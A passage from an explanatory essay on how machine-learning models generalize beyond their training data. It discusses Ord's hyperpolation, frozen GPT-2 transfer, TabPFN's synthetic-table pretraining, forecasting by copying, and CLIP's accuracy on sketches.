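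One of Ord's examples is the light that a lamp casts on a wall. Suppose we have only measured a wall 1 unit from the lamp, where the edge of the bright patch has a height of √(x² + 1) at horizontal position x, and we want to predict its height on a wall 2 units away. Ord suggests reading the 1 as d², where d is the distance from the lamp to the wall. The height is then √(x² + d²), which describes a cone of light. The following formulas all give the same height on the wall we measured.

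| Formula | Height at x = 0, wall at 1 | Height at x = 0, wall at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| √(x² + 1), unaffected by distance | 1 | 1 |
| √(x² + d) | 1 | 1.41 |
| √(x² + d²) | 1 | 2 |

Ord accepts that no answer is uniquely correct, and the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation. The method is most likely to work when the whole is simpler than the slice. A cone, for example, is simpler than a hyperbola because it needs no unexplained constant. The same reasoning suggests that the curve cos(√(x² + 400)) is a slice through circular ripples, 20 units from their centre. The slice crosses the ripples at many distances and angles, so the data contain some evidence that only distance from the centre matters. Readings from empty cars give no similar evidence about the effect of a load, because y = x² is already about as simple as a law can be. Goodman's examples also showed that the terms we use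 can affect which law is simpler.

Ord explains that programs that turn a photograph into a short video are not really hyperpolating, even though a photograph has no variation in time, because they learned from videos, in which time did vary. Each training example was a starting frame together with what followed, so the program learned how such scenes usually continue. Ord also suspected in 2024 that generative models were poor at hyperpolation in general, citing their apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science. That evidence no longer holds after the proofs of 2026.

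### A language model applied to images and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, took GPT-2, a network trained on text, and froze nearly all of it. They replaced its input and output layers and trained the new ones, along with the numbers that mark each item's position and some that rescale signals between layers. For small photographs, the parts they trained made up 0.086 per cent of the network. These parts handled each patch of an image separately, so the network could compare patches only through connections trained solely on text.

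The network then classified images and predicted which of 1,195 folds a protein has. To find out what training on text had contributed, Lu and his co-authors repeated the test with networks frozen after other training or no training.

| Training before freezing | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Recalling strings of zeros and ones | 97.8% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
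| Images | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| None (random weights) | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

Most of the accuracy on images did not depend on earlier training. A random network with retrained ends reached 91.7 per cent on digits, about the same as a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Training on text added 6 points, but training on recalling meaningless strings added nearly as much, so whatever helped with digits can't have been specific to language. The protein results are the best evidence that language training itself helps, and Lu and colleagues suggest that a protein, like a sentence, is a sequence of separate units with a kind of grammar. But on proteins the network was still wrong seven times out of eight. Lu and colleagues also report that the frozen network did about as well as fully trained ones, but some of those were smaller networks whose scores they took from other studies.

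Other researchers built forecasting programs in the same way, putting a language model between new input and output layers. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested three such programs by removing the language model or replacing it with one simple layer. The forecasts generally got no worse, and many improved. A good score from a program containing a language model is therefore not evidence that the language model helped, because the new layers may account for the whole score. This doesn't overturn the result on proteins.

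### Training on invented tables

TabPFN, which was among the best models on small data sets in the comparison by Erickson and colleagues, was trained on artificial data and then used on real data without retraining. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, fed random numbers into it, and passed them along the links through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. It then picked some points in the network as the features and another as the value to predict. TabPFN had to fill in values that the program had hidden.

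To use TabPFN on a real table, we give it all the training rows with their answers, and the new rows without answers. It fills in the missing answers in one pass without changing its weights, so it is a trained model that acts as a learner. Its inductive bias comes from the program that generated its training tables. Hollmann and colleagues describe its predictions as approximately those of someone who expects real tables to resemble the generated ones. If we gave it the five braking readings, its prediction at speed 10 would depend on how such curves usually continued in the generated tables.

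On 29 real classification data sets with up to 10,000 rows, Hollmann and colleagues scored each method from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. TabPFN averaged 0.939, and the strongest rival on default settings, the boosted-tree program CatBoost, averaged 0.752. Tuning CatBoost for up to four hours raised its score only to 0.822. This transfer is impressive, but the invented training tables have the same format as the real ones, and a causal network can produce a great variety of tables. The invented tables also left room for improvement, since *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued the training on real tables and got better predictions on 29 small data sets.

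These tests used random splits. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three pretrained models with eight older methods on 142 data sets. For some data sets, the test data came from whole groups left out of training, such as a hospital or a country, or from after a certain date. The pretrained models led on small data sets and random splits, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks were better on new groups and on very large tables. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and this makes the unfavourable results more credible. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no advantage for pretrained models over older methods on medical data.

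Pretraining also did not protect the models against a change of source. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three data sets. In one test, the models received examples of voters from other regions and made predictions about voters in the American South. The typical loss in AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060, and models that did better on the original source also tended to do better on the new one. Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real tables gives no extra robustness, but this conclusion is unreliable because they count the 2025 version of TabPFN as trained on real data, when all its training tables were synthetic.

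The gap on harder splits has since narrowed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the version released in September 2026 ranks first overall on seven benchmarks. Tuned neural networks still do better on new groups, later dates and very large tables, but on tables with up to 100,000 rows, the new version matches the best older methods on new groups and later dates.

TabPFN-3.5 also leads on tables that include text and photographs, but it did not process the photographs itself. A separate network trained on images first described each picture, and the researchers reduced the description to 30 numbers, which TabPFN-3.5 received as ordinary columns. Because the image network did the conversion, this result does not show that TabPFN-3.5 can apply what it learned from tables to images.

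### Forecasting by copying

Several companies have trained networks on hundreds of billions of measurements from many fields to forecast a new series from its recent history without retraining. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) compared six of these models with a method that requires no training. It takes the last few values of the series, finds the most similar earlier stretch, and copies what came next. If the series is 3, 7, 5, 1, 3, 7, the last two values match the first two, so the forecast is 5, 1. This is a nearest-neighbour method whose stored examples are pieces of the series itself.

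Six models were tested on simulations of 135 chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly but similar states keep coming back. Each model received 512 values and forecast the next 300. Simply copying from the earlier values was more accurate than any of the six models, and it needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, the best of the networks that share the design used for language models. Chronos often copies from the earlier values too, which probably explains why it did well. Several of the other models' forecasts soon drifted towards the average value, much as image classifiers drift towards a constant answer when their inputs become unfamiliar.

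Zhang and Gilpin also tried other systems, two of them with real measurements. The table gives the average error over the next 50 values for copying and two of the six models.

| Data | Copying | Chronos | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.213 |
| Simulated turbulence | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 |

Copying did better than Moirai on heartbeats, but the errors varied so much between recordings that the difference may be due to chance. The result for the circuits is clearer.

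Like other nearest-neighbour methods, copying needs much more history when a system's states vary in more dimensions. It also never forecasts a value higher than any in the history, so it can't continue a rising trend. Chronos did better than copying when the history was short, and Zhang and Gilpin think this is because Chronos can continue a local trend. The chaotic systems suited copying because they had no lasting trend, whereas sales and prices often have one. These results show that an accurate forecast of a system a model has never encountered is weak evidence that it has learned how such systems work, but they don't show that the trained models only copy.

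The same idea may explain how some language models forecast numbers without retraining. Networks trained on text develop parts called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. This is useful in text, where names and phrases recur, and it works equally well on a repeating series of numbers. Zhang and Gilpin propose this explanation but didn't test it on language models. The explanation fits the result that training on string recall helped a frozen network classify digits.

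Pretraining on tables can also carry over to forecasting. Prior Labs reports that the general version of TabPFN-3.5, with no further training on time series, beat an earlier version specialised for them. A program around the model converts the series into a table, so here too the model receives the new type of data in a familiar format.

### Had the model already trained on sketches?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, links images with text. OpenAI trained its two networks together on 400 million captioned pictures, until a picture and its caption produced similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, a program compares the picture's list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the caption with the closest match. CLIP can connect the two types of data because it was trained on paired examples of both.

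CLIP also classified sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks, which had trained almost entirely on photographs from ImageNet. Its training pictures came from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings, so it had probably seen both in training, though many researchers took the result as evidence that it generalises to new kinds of image.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that a CLIP model correctly classified about 69 per cent of test sketches that had a near-duplicate in the training data, and about 35 per cent of those with nothing similar. They then removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, about 8 million out of 201 million, and trained a new model. It scored 44.8 per cent on sketches, compared with 50.2 per cent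 without the removal. A network trained only on ImageNet, and equally good at photographs, would be expected to score about 14 per cent. Close matches therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Removing sketches that resembled the test sketches still left millions of others, from which a model could have learned what sketches look like in general. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style from the training data in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier on most of them to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and used it to select 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP models on these photographs and on other collections of the same size.

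| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. The remaining 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing among hundreds of labels, so some of what the model learned from photographs carried over. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the classifier was set to be right about 98 per cent of the time and may have left some renditions in the training data. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs alone would not recover the lost accuracy.

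The two studies are compatible if CLIP can learn what a dog looks like from photographs, learn the style of sketches from drawings of other things, and combine the two. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by controlling which styles and objects appeared in training. All the models in the table were tested on sketches of the same objects, but training included sketches of those objects only in the last row.

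| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not in that list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of other styles, without any sketches, closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of some of the possible answers made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to assume that every sketch shows one of the objects that appeared as sketches in training. When they trained it instead on sketches of objects that were not possible answers, the shortcut no longer led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose by almost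 9 points.

The models failed on quick doodles of a few lines each, even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues examined the networks' intermediate layers and found that sketches and clip art shared many internal features with the other styles, but doodles shared few, so the models had learned little that they could use on doodles.
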